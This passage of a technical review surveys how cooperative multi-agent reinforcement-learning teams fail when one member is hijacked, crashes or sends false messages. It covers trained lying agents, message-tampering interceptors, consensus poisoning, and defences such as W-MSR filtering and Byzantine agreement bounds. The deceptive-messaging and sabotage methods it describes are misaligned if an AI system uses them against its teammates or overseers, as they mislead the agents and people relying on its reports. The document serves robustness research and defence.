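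The first team would have lost no reward in training by going on to the second button. With a working partner, the episode ends as soon as the partner reaches that button, and until then each step reduces the reward by 1 whether the agent walks towards the button or wanders. The useful habit therefore earned no more reward than the useless one, and the team happened to learn the useless one.

The crash-trained agent succeeded because it had a default that works whether or not its partner has crashed. Like the other agent, it couldn't see that its partner had frozen, so a narrow view alone doesn't explain why the other agent failed.

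Something similar seems to happen in StarCraft. On a map with eight Stalkers against three Stalkers and five Zealots, Zhao and colleagues' QMIX team learned to attack continuously, which is good enough when all eight units work. When some are out of action, the team would do better if a few Stalkers drew the Zealots away while the rest concentrated their fire on the enemy Stalkers. Training gave the team little incentive to learn this because attacking continuously already won. In another replay, a Marine that acted at random disrupted a healthy Marine nearby. These single replays illustrate the explanation but don't measure how often it applies.

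In Liu and colleagues' deception task, the compromised agent's partner failed to adjust. When the compromised agent left the decoy landmark, its partner stayed at the target, which revealed the target to the opponent.

Given the retraining results, the best-supported explanation is that the other members face unfamiliar situations. In the button task and on 2s3z, teams coped much better with a missing member after the researchers changed their training. However, training with crashes both gives the honest members experience of a failing teammate and rewards them for responding sensibly. The experiments don't show how much each of these contributes.

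Honest members may sometimes try to counter an attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that honest vehicles at a simulated intersection changed their actions more from one step to the next as the attack did more harm, and interprets this as an attempt to compensate. Erratic driving could produce the same changes, but the attacker predicted the honest vehicles' responses better when its model included compensation, which favours this interpretation.

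### A convention is a bet on the partner

Members could behave robustly in the button task without lowering the team's score. In other tasks robust behaviour lowers it, because the best way to work together is also the most dangerous if a partner doesn't keep to it. For example, consider a small game in which an honest member chooses between two actions. Action A is the team's convention, and yields 8 if the partner also plays A but −12 if the partner plays B. Action B yields 6 whatever the partner does.

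If the partner deviates from the convention with probability $p$, the expected reward for A is

$$8(1-p) - 12p = 8 - 20p.$$

The honest member scores 2 more with A than with B when its partner cooperates, and 18 less when the partner deviates. A is therefore better on average only if the probability of deviation, $p$, is below 0.1. In training with perfect partners, $p$ is 0, so the honest member learns to play A.

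A can still be the sensible choice. If one partner in a hundred deviates, A earns 7.8 on average and B earns 6. But an adversary can deviate every time, and the honest member then gets −12 each time until it abandons the convention. To switch to B in time, the member needs a belief about whether its partner is still reliable, and ordinary training gives it no reason to form one.

Focus fire probably works like action A. A unit that joins in exposes itself for little benefit if the others shoot at different targets. The minority-influence attack of Li, Guo and colleagues broke up this kind of coordination. The convention's failure is therefore well documented, but it is harder to say whether following it was a gamble in the sense of the game, with a safer alternative that does worse in normal play.

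The evidence is mixed on whether robust training makes a team perform worse. Lee and colleagues' robust team won 99.5% of its undisturbed battles on 2s3z, slightly more than the ordinary QMIX team. But on a map where eight Marines face five Zealots, Zhao and colleagues found that training with a constant crash rate of 1% lowered the win rate from 94.1% to 86.9% in tests with that same crash rate. An adaptive schedule, which raised the crash rate as the team improved, avoided this drop.

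### Value estimates away from the usual actions

In QMIX, the team value never falls when a member's own value rises, so at any given moment each member has one ranking of its actions, whatever its partner is doing. In the game above, the ranking should depend on the partner, because the better action is whichever one the partner plays.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, worked out what this restriction does to the estimates. In one example, two agents have three actions each. The team earns 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one of them does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX's best fit gives the pair that earns 8 a value of −12 and gets every other pair right. It can't raise that one estimate without overvaluing pairs that earn −12 or undervaluing pairs that earn 0, and these errors would outweigh the improvement. The team therefore chooses a pair that earns 0.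 More exploration wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the learner knows the true reward of every pair.

That calculation weights all joint actions equally. In practice, as Rashid and colleagues point out, training weights each joint action in proportion to how often the team has taken it. For example, suppose each member in the two-action game plays A in 99% of training steps and deviates, independently, in 1%. The monotonic table below best fits this experience.

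| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward for A | 8 | −12 |
| True reward for B | 6 | 6 |
| QMIX's estimate for A | 8 | −11.82 |
| QMIX's estimate for B | 6 | −11.82 |

The estimates are right when the partner cooperates. When the partner deviates, they rate the safe action as disastrous as the convention, an error of almost 18. This error has little effect on the fit because both members deviate together in only one step out of 10,000. The honest member doesn't use the table during play, but its own action values come from the same fit, and the value for A is higher than the value for B.

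The restriction can also distort QMIX's values in a way that makes the team too cautious rather than too exposed, if the members experiment more in training. When each member deviates in more than about 1.2% of steps, the best fit changes, and the honest member's own values rank B above A. It then chooses B, which earns 2 less in normal play but is safe from a saboteur.

Rashid and colleagues' Weighted QMIX gives less weight to most of the inferior joint actions so that it can value the best one accurately. They prove that, with suitable weights, an idealised version always finds the best joint action, but note that its estimates for low-weight joint actions are probably less accurate. This trade-off is reasonable if everyone cooperates, but a saboteur brings about exactly those low-weight joint actions.

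The distortion is therefore proved, at least for idealised QMIX, but the proof doesn't establish that the distortion causes the collapses in StarCraft. MAPPO teams collapse as well, even though MAPPO has no monotonic mixing network. Lee and colleagues attacked both kinds of team on 2s3z by hiding parts of the team from each other and altering some actions. The QMIX team's win rate fell to 3.1% and the MAPPO team's to 11.3%. MAPPO's critic may have a milder form of the same problem, since it too learns mostly from situations that a working team gets into, but that is an inference from how it trains.

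### The 82,620-experiment study

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few games. In October 2025, Li, Mao and colleagues looked for general patterns across four environments, 13 kinds of disturbance and 15 hyperparameters (settings the designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate). The environments provided 18 tasks: six for robot hands, six for drone swarms, three for traffic lights and three for voltage control.

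Li, Mao and colleagues made 34 versions by changing one hyperparameter at a time from the default settings. They trained each version on 18 tasks with five random seeds, which gave about 3,000 teams. They then tested each team in 27 conditions: undisturbed, during each of the 13 disturbances, and after each disturbance had ended. The headline figure of 82,620 is the number of these tests.

Of the thirteen disturbances, six affected observations, six affected actions, and one changed physical properties of the environment, such as mass. The disturbances in each group of six were random, chosen greedily to do immediate damage, or learned, and were applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one.

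Tuning for cooperation helped with mild disturbances, but it helped less as the disturbances did more damage. This trend was strong, with a coefficient of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. It fits the idea that honest members rely on familiar situations. General skill still helps when a mild disturbance leaves the team close to what it knows, but it helps less when a severe one puts the team in an unfamiliar situation.

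Robustness to one kind of disturbance also failed to carry over to other kinds, and robustness to disturbances affecting all agents failed to carry over to those affecting only one. The paper calls these forms of robustness "uncorrelated", which is a little too strong. Its tests show that correlations between different kinds are significantly lower than correlations within a kind, but not that they are zero. The statistical evidence is weaker for the comparison between all agents and one. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a team has a single, general ability to cope.

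Teams trained with MADDPG withstood disturbed actions better than teams trained with MAPPO or its relative HAPPO, but disturbed observations less well. Li, Mao and colleagues point out that MADDPG adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so its teams learn with slightly unreliable members. This supports the familiarity explanation, although the methods differ in other ways.

They also found that robustness and resilience kept changing after ordinary performance had levelled off. So two snapshots of a team can perform equally well in normal play but differ in how well they handle trouble. One would expect this if, as in the button task, the training reward hardly depends on behaviour when a teammate fails.

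In some cases, the policy failed because it treated two situations alike when they produced similar observation histories but needed slightly different responses. Li, Mao and colleagues call this *state aliasing*. A teammate that is late and one that isn't coming could easily be such a pair.

The study is limited evidence about saboteurs because its attacks on actions were much milder than a hijack. It also covers only policy-gradient methods, so it can't show how much QMIX's value estimates matter.

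### One set of weights for everyone

Members that share one set of network weights could all have the same weakness, so an observation that misleads one Marine would mislead any other in the same position. In a related argument, Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that training with shared weights assumes that all agents follow the same policy, which makes that policy more vulnerable when a disturbance changes how some of them behave.

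Across the 18 tasks, sharing weights often reduced robustness and resilience, and the overall effect was statistically significant. But it also reduced performance without any disturbance, so the harm may not come from a shared weakness. A simpler explanation is that the junctions in a road network, or the nodes in a power grid, need different policies, which are hard to learn with one set of weights.

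Li, Mao and colleagues found that sharing helped when the agents were all of one kind, and they recommend it for such teams. In additional tests on three common simulated benchmarks, sharing improved performance only on SMAC. Most of the evidence that one bad member can ruin a team comes from that benchmark.

Teammates that share weights may also share a weakness, which is a plausible explanation that no one has tested directly. A direct test would train two teams of identical units, one with shared weights and one with separate weights, until they win equally often. It would then put the same kind of saboteur in each team, trained afresh against that team. If the team with shared weights lost more often, a common weakness would be a good explanation.

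## How can false messages mislead a team?

Agents that learn to communicate rely on each other's messages much as they rely on their own sensors, so a compromised member can mislead the others while its own behaviour looks normal. In one recent test, false messages cut a StarCraft team's win rate from 81.2% to 27.8%. Some attacked teams do worse than teams that never communicated.

### A code that only the team knows

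SMAC has no message channel, but researchers often add one to the agents' networks. At each step, an agent's network turns what the agent has seen into a message, usually a short list of numbers. The receivers' networks combine the incoming messages and feed the result into their policies, alongside their own observations. The numbers have no preset meaning. *The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) describes how the sender learns to encode something useful while the receiver learns to act on it.

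*When to Communicate* (2026) explains CommNet, one of the first such methods. Each agent $j$ keeps a hidden state $h_j$, a list of numbers that summarises its history, and broadcasts it. In a team of $N$, agent $i$ receives the average of its teammates' hidden states:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} h_j .$$

Later methods are more selective. IC3Net, for example, gives each agent a learned switch that controls whether the agent sends a message. In another method, RIAL, agents choose their messages from a small fixed set of symbols, much as they choose actions.

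Like focus fire, a learned code is a convention, and ordinary training gives the receivers no reason to doubt it. People can't easily check it either. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), three robots mapped their surroundings by exchanging neural networks, and false networks were hard to tell from genuine ones. The honest robots' model ended up almost identical to the attacker's.

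### Normal behaviour, false reports

A member that fights as usual but lies about what it sees is much harder to catch than a Stalker that walks away from a battle, as Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. Because the lying member still does its own share of the work, any loss must come from how its messages affect the others. Experiments with false messages are therefore better than most sabotage experiments at measuring how far honest members can be misled.

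Encryption can stop an outsider from reading or altering messages in transit, but it doesn't help if the intruder controls the sender, because the message is already false when the sender encrypts it. Piazza and colleagues count any message that makes its recipient perform worse as harmful, whatever the sender's intent, and a broken sensor could produce one. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tests traffic lights whose queue information is inverted, so that a busy road looks empty to the network.

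### One extreme report and an average

Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves according to the average of the GPS positions its teammates report. Suppose there are $n$ reports, the honest ones average $\bar{x}$, and a single liar reports $y$. The agent then heads for

$$\frac{(n-1)\bar{x} + y}{n} = \bar{x} + \frac{y - \bar{x}}{n}.$$

If a team chooses its destination by averaging $n$ reported positions, one liar can move the destination by a distance $d$ by reporting a position $nd$ away from the honest members' average. With ten reports, the liar can move it 50 metres by reporting a position 500 metres from that average. Adding honest members doesn't solve the problem, because the liar can exaggerate more.

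When a receiver averages the positions that agents report, a liar's influence is limited only if the receiver rejects impossible values. If all the agents are known to be in a field 100 metres wide, one liar among ten can move the average by at most 10 metres.

CommNet averages hidden states instead of positions, so an agent that sends a false state can shift the average in the same way. The effect on the receiver's actions is harder to predict because a network processes the average before the receiver acts.

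### A selfish agent that learned to lie

An agent can learn to lie even if nothing rewards it for harming the team. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained cooperative teams on a grid, then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward, while the others kept their policies. Agents passed messages to their neighbours, who combined them and passed the result on, so a lie could reach agents outside the liar's own range.

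In the coverage task, six agents earned rewards for entering cells that no agent had visited. A "split" version rewarded only cells on the right side of the map. In path planning, each of sixteen agents had to reach its own goal, and no two could occupy the same cell. The table gives the average return of a cooperative agent.

| Team | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
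| All cooperative, with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| All cooperative, without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| One selfish member that sends no messages | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| One selfish member that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| The same, after the others retrained | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

In path planning, a silent selfish member lowered each of the other agents' performance by only 1.1, but its false messages lowered it by another 19.1. In all three tasks, the cooperative agents did worse with the liar than agents in a team that never had messages, although in split coverage the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

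When the selfish agent could send messages, its own return more than doubled in coverage and path planning and more than tripled in split coverage. In the two coverage tasks, this gain came mostly at the other agents' expense, and the six agents' combined return changed little. In coverage, it was about 339 when the selfish agent was silent and 332 when it lied, and in split coverage it was 265 in both cases. In path planning, the combined return fell from about 438 to 171, because the liar gained 20 while the others lost a total of 287.

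To check whether the messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct an honest agent's observation from its message. Its reconstructions from the selfish agent's messages didn't match what that agent had seen. The honest agents still interpreted these messages as if an honest agent had sent them, and their internal estimates of which cells the team had covered became wrong. The messages therefore misled them even if the selfish agent had only invented a new code.

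The selfish agent gained nothing from communicating when the agents worked in physically separate areas and had nothing to compete for. An adversary rewarded for the team's losses would presumably have reason to lie even in that setting.

Retraining the honest agents alongside the liar restored most of their performance and left the liar with a lower return than it had earned when silent. However, the liar couldn't adapt, so the result doesn't show that retraining would work against one that keeps learning.

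*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) followed up this work with a smaller team of agents. When the selfish agent sent correct messages, the team did about as well as when that agent sent none, so the lies had caused most of the damage. Retraining also made a defence fitted to the team's old messages stop working, probably because the honest agents had changed how they encoded their messages.

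### Lies trained to do damage

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained liars specifically to hurt cooperative teams. They gave a randomly chosen member an extra network, which sees the member's history, its incoming messages and the honest message $m^{\text{out}}$ it was about to send. The network then produces a change to that message. The member's actions still follow its ordinary policy, although false messages may affect what it hears back. In simplified form, the network learns to maximise

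$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|m^{\text{out}} - m^{\text{adv}}\right\|^2\right],$$

where $m^{\text{adv}}$ is the message it actually sends. The first term rewards the liar for lowering the team return. The second penalises it for straying from the honest message, which is meant to make the lie harder to detect, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty. The attacker doesn't need the teammates' network weights, but it does need to know the team's reward while it trains.

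They attacked three communication methods:

- CommNet, on a grid where three predators must cooperate to catch six prey. The return fell by 40%, and by 33% in a version that penalised failed catches.
- TarMAC, in which agents learn whom to address, on a traffic task where cars must cross junctions without colliding. The success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% on the easy map and from 94.9% to 88.75% on the hard one.
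- NDQ, which keeps messages short, on StarCraft maps where the units need to communicate. The win rate fell sharply.

The drop on the hard traffic map may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval extends 7.29 points either way. The CommNet losses probably understate the danger, because Xue and colleagues stopped training the lying agent once the return reached a preset level.

The liar had to learn how to mislead the team. At the start of training, when it added little more than random noise to its messages, CommNet's return hardly fell. In teams of four with two liars, the attack became effective in fewer training steps, even though the liars could not coordinate with each other.

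The penalty for straying from honest messages didn't always keep the false ones similar to them. In one StarCraft example, the false messages looked quite different and changed which action a teammate rated best. A receiver with a model of honest messages might have detected the difference. Building a filter that does this, or a policy with a guarantee against false messages, is a separate problem.

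### Small changes, arbitrary changes and several liars

Threat models for messages differ in where the attacker sits and how much it may change.

| Work | Which messages the attacker changes | Limit on the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenkamp and Prorok | Those one member sends | None |
| Xue and colleagues | Those one or two members send | A penalty for distance from the honest message |
| Sun and colleagues | Fewer than half of those one victim receives | None |
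| Wu and colleagues | Those an interceptor catches between members | A penalty for each flipped bit |
| Standen and colleagues | Some of those one victim receives at each step | A maximum distance per message |

In the averaging example, the attacker's effect depends heavily on the limit placed on its changes. An attacker that may change every report by at most $\epsilon$ can move the average by at most $\epsilon$, while one that may change a single report arbitrarily can move it any distance. Small changes to every message are a reasonable model of interference on a radio link. Arbitrary changes to a few messages are a more realistic model of a hijacked sender, because nothing forces the intruder to stay close to the truth.

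Sun and colleagues let the attacker control fewer than half the messages, so that most remain honest. Even then, an attacker that had learned to mislead one agent in a food-gathering or stock-keeping task sometimes made that agent do worse than one that received no messages.

An interceptor can mislead a team by altering its messages, without controlling any member. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues used an interceptor that flipped bits in the team's 16-bit messages. It first learned to imitate the team's policies from recorded observations, messages and actions. It had no access to the team's reward, so it treated the team's usual behavior as good and tried to push the team away from it.

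The learned flips did more damage than the same number of random ones. In a chase, the predators' occasional view of the prey protected them from random flips, which had almost no effect, but the attacker's learned flips still misled them.

### Stronger attacks since 2025

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, report some of the largest losses. They attacked T2MAC and I2C, two methods in which agents learn whom to communicate with. The learned attack uses false messages trained to minimise the victim's reward, while the random attack uses valid message values chosen at random. The table shows how often the teams completed each task.

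| Task | Method | No attack | Learned lies | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | T2MAC | 81.2% | 27.8% | 32.1% |
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | I2C | 76.9% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| Navigation | T2MAC | 87.4% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| Navigation | I2C | 80.1% | 24.3% | 30.8% |
| Traffic | T2MAC | 91.7% | 45.8% | 43.6% |
| Traffic | I2C | 85.2% | 37.7% | 38.2% |
| Predator-prey | T2MAC | 88.6% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
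| Predator-prey | I2C | 82.4% | 32.5% | 35.7% |

Random messages did nearly as much damage as learned lies. This need not contradict the CommNet result, because there the noise was added to a true message, whereas a randomly generated message may have nothing to do with the truth. In the traffic task, random messages even hurt T2MAC slightly more than learned ones, so the learned attack can't have been the worst possible one.

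Ma and colleagues blame the losses partly on these teams' uneven use of their channels. With T2MAC, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication, so an attacker that disrupts a few busy channels can affect much of the team.

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, assumed an attacker with full access to the agents' networks that alters messages to one victim at a time. On a traffic map with up to 20 cars that share their observations, average collisions per episode rose from 0.14 to 22 when the attacker acted in about three quarters of the steps. The harm depended heavily on timing. Under one rule for choosing when to attack, every attack changed the victim's action, but collisions rose only to 0.17. In a navigation task, some attacks improved the team's reward because the agents' normal actions weren't the best ones.

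Teams that used RIAL's symbols were much harder to disrupt. On the same traffic map, their collisions rose from 0.16 to at most 0.67. But the test's limit on the attacker favoured these teams. The attacker could move a message by a total distance of only 1. Each symbol was a pair of numbers, both either 1 or −1, so turning one symbol into another meant changing at least one number by 2. A hijacked member faces no such limit and can send the wrong symbol.

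## What do the classic results on unreliable computers say is possible?

Honest parties can agree despite hostile ones if the honest parties are numerous enough, are well enough connected, and know an upper limit on how many parties are hostile. Without signed messages, more than two thirds of the parties must be honest. Computer scientists and control engineers proved these results for processors and sensor networks, and designers of learning teams have since borrowed from them. The guarantees cover agreement on a value, such as an order or a position, but don't protect against a member that does harm through its actions.

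### Three generals and one traitor

In the problem that Lamport and colleagues posed in 1982, several generals camped around a city must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger and some of them are traitors. They could vote on whether to attack or retreat and follow the majority, as long as all the loyal generals counted the same votes. A traitor can make their counts differ by telling one general "attack" and another "retreat".

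The problem therefore comes down to how one general can send his view to the rest. Lamport and colleagues call the sender the commander and the receivers lieutenants, and they set two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

With three generals and one traitor, no method can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they follow the commander's order if he is loyal. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. If the commander is the traitor, he sent two different orders and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has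 to retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can then split the army by telling Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat.

The bound for larger groups follows from this case. Suppose some method let $3f$ generals cope with $f$ traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the roles of $f$ generals. One traitor among the three would control only $f$ roles, so the method would also work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with $f$ traitors therefore takes at least $3f+1$ generals. The bound is the same for rough agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within, say, ten minutes of each other.

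Four generals can agree on a plan even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants relay honestly, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision. With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to relay the relayed messages. The method takes 9 messages for one traitor among four generals and 156 for two among seven.

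Signatures remove the bound because they restrict what a traitor can lie about. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed order unnoticed, Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order from a loyal commander. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants discover this when they compare them. Both lieutenants then hold the same two orders and can apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues proved that signed messages work with any number of traitors, provided the loyal generals can reach each other without relying on traitors to relay messages. Robot swarms that record their reports on a blockchain also rely on signatures. But signatures, like encryption, don't stop a hijacked member from sending a false report.

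### When nobody knows how long to wait

Lamport and colleagues assumed that a general can detect a missing message, which in practice requires knowing how long to wait for it. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) drops that assumption. In its model, several running programs, or processes, each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on the same value. No process sends false messages, and every message sent to a working process eventually arrives, but it may take any length of time. The only possible fault is that one process stops without notice. Even so, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others ever decide, because they can't distinguish a stopped process from a slow one.

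The proof first shows that at least one starting position is open, meaning that either decision is still possible. If none were open, the inputs alone would fix every outcome, and some two starting positions that differ only in one process's input would lead to different outcomes. But if that process stopped before doing anything, the others would have the same information in both cases and would have to make the same decision, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then proved that, from any open position, some order of message deliveries leads to another open one, with every message still delivered eventually. An unlucky sequence of delays can therefore keep the processes undecided indefinitely.

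This is less of an obstacle than it may sound. Fischer and colleagues pointed to two ways around it: assuming something about timing, or accepting a procedure that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty. Most simulated teams also move in step with a shared clock. The problem is more likely to matter for robots on an unreliable radio link, where too short a time limit makes the team give up on healthy members.

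### Averaging without the extremes

Agents often agree on a number, such as a temperature or a meeting point, by repeated averaging. At each step, every agent replaces its value with an average of its own value and those of its neighbours, the agents it receives messages from. If every agent does this in a suitably connected network, the values converge. But one agent that never changes its value can draw all the others to that value, however many there are.

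LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simple defence called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The designer chooses a number $F$, the most bad neighbours that an honest agent should have to cope with. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It sorts the values it received from its neighbours.
2. It discards the $F$ highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the $F$ lowest of the values below its own.
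3. It averages what remains with its own value.

For example, let $F=1$, and suppose an agent has the value 5 and receives 3, 4, 5, 6 and 100. The plain average of all six numbers is 20.5. Under W-MSR, the agent discards 100 and 3 and averages 5, 4, 5 and 6, which gives 5. The agent doesn't need to know who is lying, but as a result it also discards an honest 3.

If the neighbour that reported 100 is the liar, the filtered average would stay between 4.25 and 5 whatever number it reported instead. The plain average of the other five numbers is 4.6, so the liar still has some influence, but only within the spread of the honest values. LeBlanc and colleagues proved more generally that in any network where no honest agent has more than $F$ bad neighbours, the honest values never leave the range they started in.

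But that range can be wide. In a simulation with 14 agents, LeBlanc and colleagues made the best-connected agent hostile. Under plain averaging, it pulled the others outside their starting range and stopped them from agreeing. Under W-MSR, the honest agents agreed, but the hostile agent could still have set the agreed value anywhere between 0 and 1 by starting there and keeping its value fixed.

### Networks that are robust enough

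Agents can stay in range without ever agreeing. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, where each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to exactly two agents in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. With $F=2$, every agent discards the two values from the other group because they are the most extreme, so no agent ever changes its value. This happens even though all eight agents are honest and the network is well connected by the usual measure, since disconnecting it would require removing five agents.

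This network lacks an agent with enough direct links to the other group. LeBlanc and colleagues formalised this requirement by calling a network *$r$-robust* if, for any two non-overlapping, non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. An agent with $F+1$ such neighbours can't discard all of their values as too high or all of them as too low, so its own value starts to move.

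A stricter version covers the case where the few well-linked agents are the bad ones. A network is *$(r,s)$-robust* if, for any two such groups, either every agent in one of the groups has $r$ neighbours outside its group, or at least $s$ agents across both groups do. The table gives the conditions under which W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement from any starting values.

| Bad agents | What they send | Condition on the network |
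|---|---|---|
| At most $F$ in total | The same value to everyone | $(F+1,F+1)$-robust, necessary and sufficient |
| At most $F$ next to any honest agent | The same value to everyone | $(2F+1)$-robust is sufficient, $(F+1)$-robust is necessary |
| Either of the above | Different values to different neighbours | The honest agents' own network is $(F+1)$-robust, necessary and sufficient |

If the whole network is $(2F+1)$-robust, it meets the last condition automatically.

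These conditions are consistent with the generals' bound. A fully linked network of $n$ agents is $r$-robust for $r$ up to $n/2$, rounded up. With $F$ Byzantine agents, the network of $n-F$ honest ones must be $(F+1)$-robust, which requires $n \ge 3F+1$. If the bad agents must send everyone the same value, as over a shared radio channel, $2F+1$ agents are enough. Much of the redundancy needed to tolerate a Byzantine member therefore comes from its ability to tell different neighbours different things.

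Checking a network for robustness is laborious because the definition covers every pair of groups, and 14 agents form about 2.4 million pairs. Designers can avoid the check by starting from an $(r,s)$-robust network and linking each new agent to at least $r+s-1$ existing ones, which keeps the network $(r,s)$-robust. However, *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) describes the general structure of robust networks as an open problem.

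Some recent work deals with networks that don't meet the robustness requirement. In one example in *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025), W-MSR failed on a network that was only 1-robust, even without an attack. Removing the bad agents also failed, because it cut off two honest agents that had been connected to the rest through one of them. The proposed remedy lets agents form new links while running. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) has a weaker goal, guaranteeing agreement among only some of the honest agents.

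### How one member can redirect a team's learning

Repeated averaging can also train a team without a central computer. Each agent receives a private reward, and the team tries to maximise the average of everyone's rewards. No agent can see that average, so each one estimates it and also keeps a critic that estimates the long-run return. After each step, an agent adjusts its estimates towards its own reward, sends their parameters to its neighbours, and averages the neighbours' parameters with its own. It then uses the result to improve its policy.

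Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied an adversary that shares its parameters like every other agent but doesn't average in the parameters it receives. They proved that all the other agents' estimates converge to the adversary's, so the whole team learns to maximise the adversary's reward.

A simplified case shows why. Let four honest agents always receive a reward of 10 and the adversary a reward of 0, so that the true average is 8. Each agent moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its own reward, and then the honest agents average all five estimates. The adversary's estimate stays at 0, and the honest agents' estimates settle at

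$$x = \frac{8\alpha}{0.2 + 0.8\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, this is about 0.4. Learning methods of this kind shrink $\alpha$ towards zero over time so that the estimates settle, and $x$ goes to zero as well. The honest agents' own rewards therefore have less and less effect, while the effect of the averaging doesn't weaken.

Figura and colleagues also trained five agents on a 6 × 6 grid, where each had to reach its own target cell. After 200 episodes, all five reached their targets when there was no adversary, but only the adversary did when there was one. This fits the theorem, because the adversary's reward depended on its own distance from its target and on collisions. The other agents would not have raised that reward by going to their own targets, and at most would have learned to keep out of the way.

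This attack happens during training, unlike most of the attacks on StarCraft teams, which begin once the policies are fixed. Retraining won't help if the adversary takes part in it.

### Filtering what the others have learned

The obvious defence, applying W-MSR's filter to each parameter separately, can fail. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one situation and −3, −2 and −1 in another. The agents describe the rewards with two parameters, a starting level and a slope. A bad agent keeps sending a level of 5 and a slope of −10. The honest agents discard the highest and lowest value of each parameter, which keeps each parameter within bounds. But the two parameters combined still push their estimate for the first situation above 3,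 which is more than any of them ever receives.

Their method filters a single number per neighbour instead. All the agents describe a situation with the same list of features $\phi$, so an honest learning step can change an agent's parameters only in the direction of $\phi$. Agent $i$, with parameters $v_i$, receives the updated parameters $\tilde v_j$ from neighbour $j$ and calculates

$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{\phi^\top(\tilde v_j - v_i)}{\alpha\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2},$$

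where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the two agents had the same parameters before the step, $\epsilon_{ij}$ is exactly the error that $j$ found in its prediction. Agent $i$ filters these numbers as in W-MSR, averages the rest, and uses the result to update its own parameters. A bad neighbour can send any list it likes, but only one number from it counts.

The proof requires a $(2F+1)$-robust network with at most $F$ Byzantine agents next to any honest one. Under these conditions, the honest agents' estimates converge to a neighbourhood of the right values. If the Byzantine agents' behaviour also stabilises, the honest agents' policies end up close to a local optimum, and how close depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. When those rewards are identical, the error in the estimates disappears, so false parameters do no lasting damage. This is encouraging because the teams in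 most attack experiments share one reward, but the proof also assumes that every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions.

In tests with five agents on a grid, Figura and colleagues compared $F=0$, meaning no filter, with $F=1$. The bad agent was greedy, stuck on constant parameters, or deliberately working against the others. The team did badly in all three cases without the filter, but the honest agents did well in each when it was used. The filter barely reduced performance when everyone was honest. These tests used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover, and each result is an average over only five training runs.

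In 2026, two papers removed the remaining error, though only for a weaker attacker. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, April 2026) traced the error to one-sided filtering. One agent may discard a neighbour's value while the neighbour keeps its own, so some agents' rewards count more than others'. In the paper's method, agents also relay the values they receive from their neighbours, so each agent gets several copies of a value by different routes. It uses the value only if at least $3F+1$ copies match. An attacker that can tamper with $F$ links in each round of messages can't forge that many. The team then learns exactly what it would have learned without an attack, if the network has enough separate routes. Unlike robustness, this condition is quick to check, but the relaying takes many more messages.

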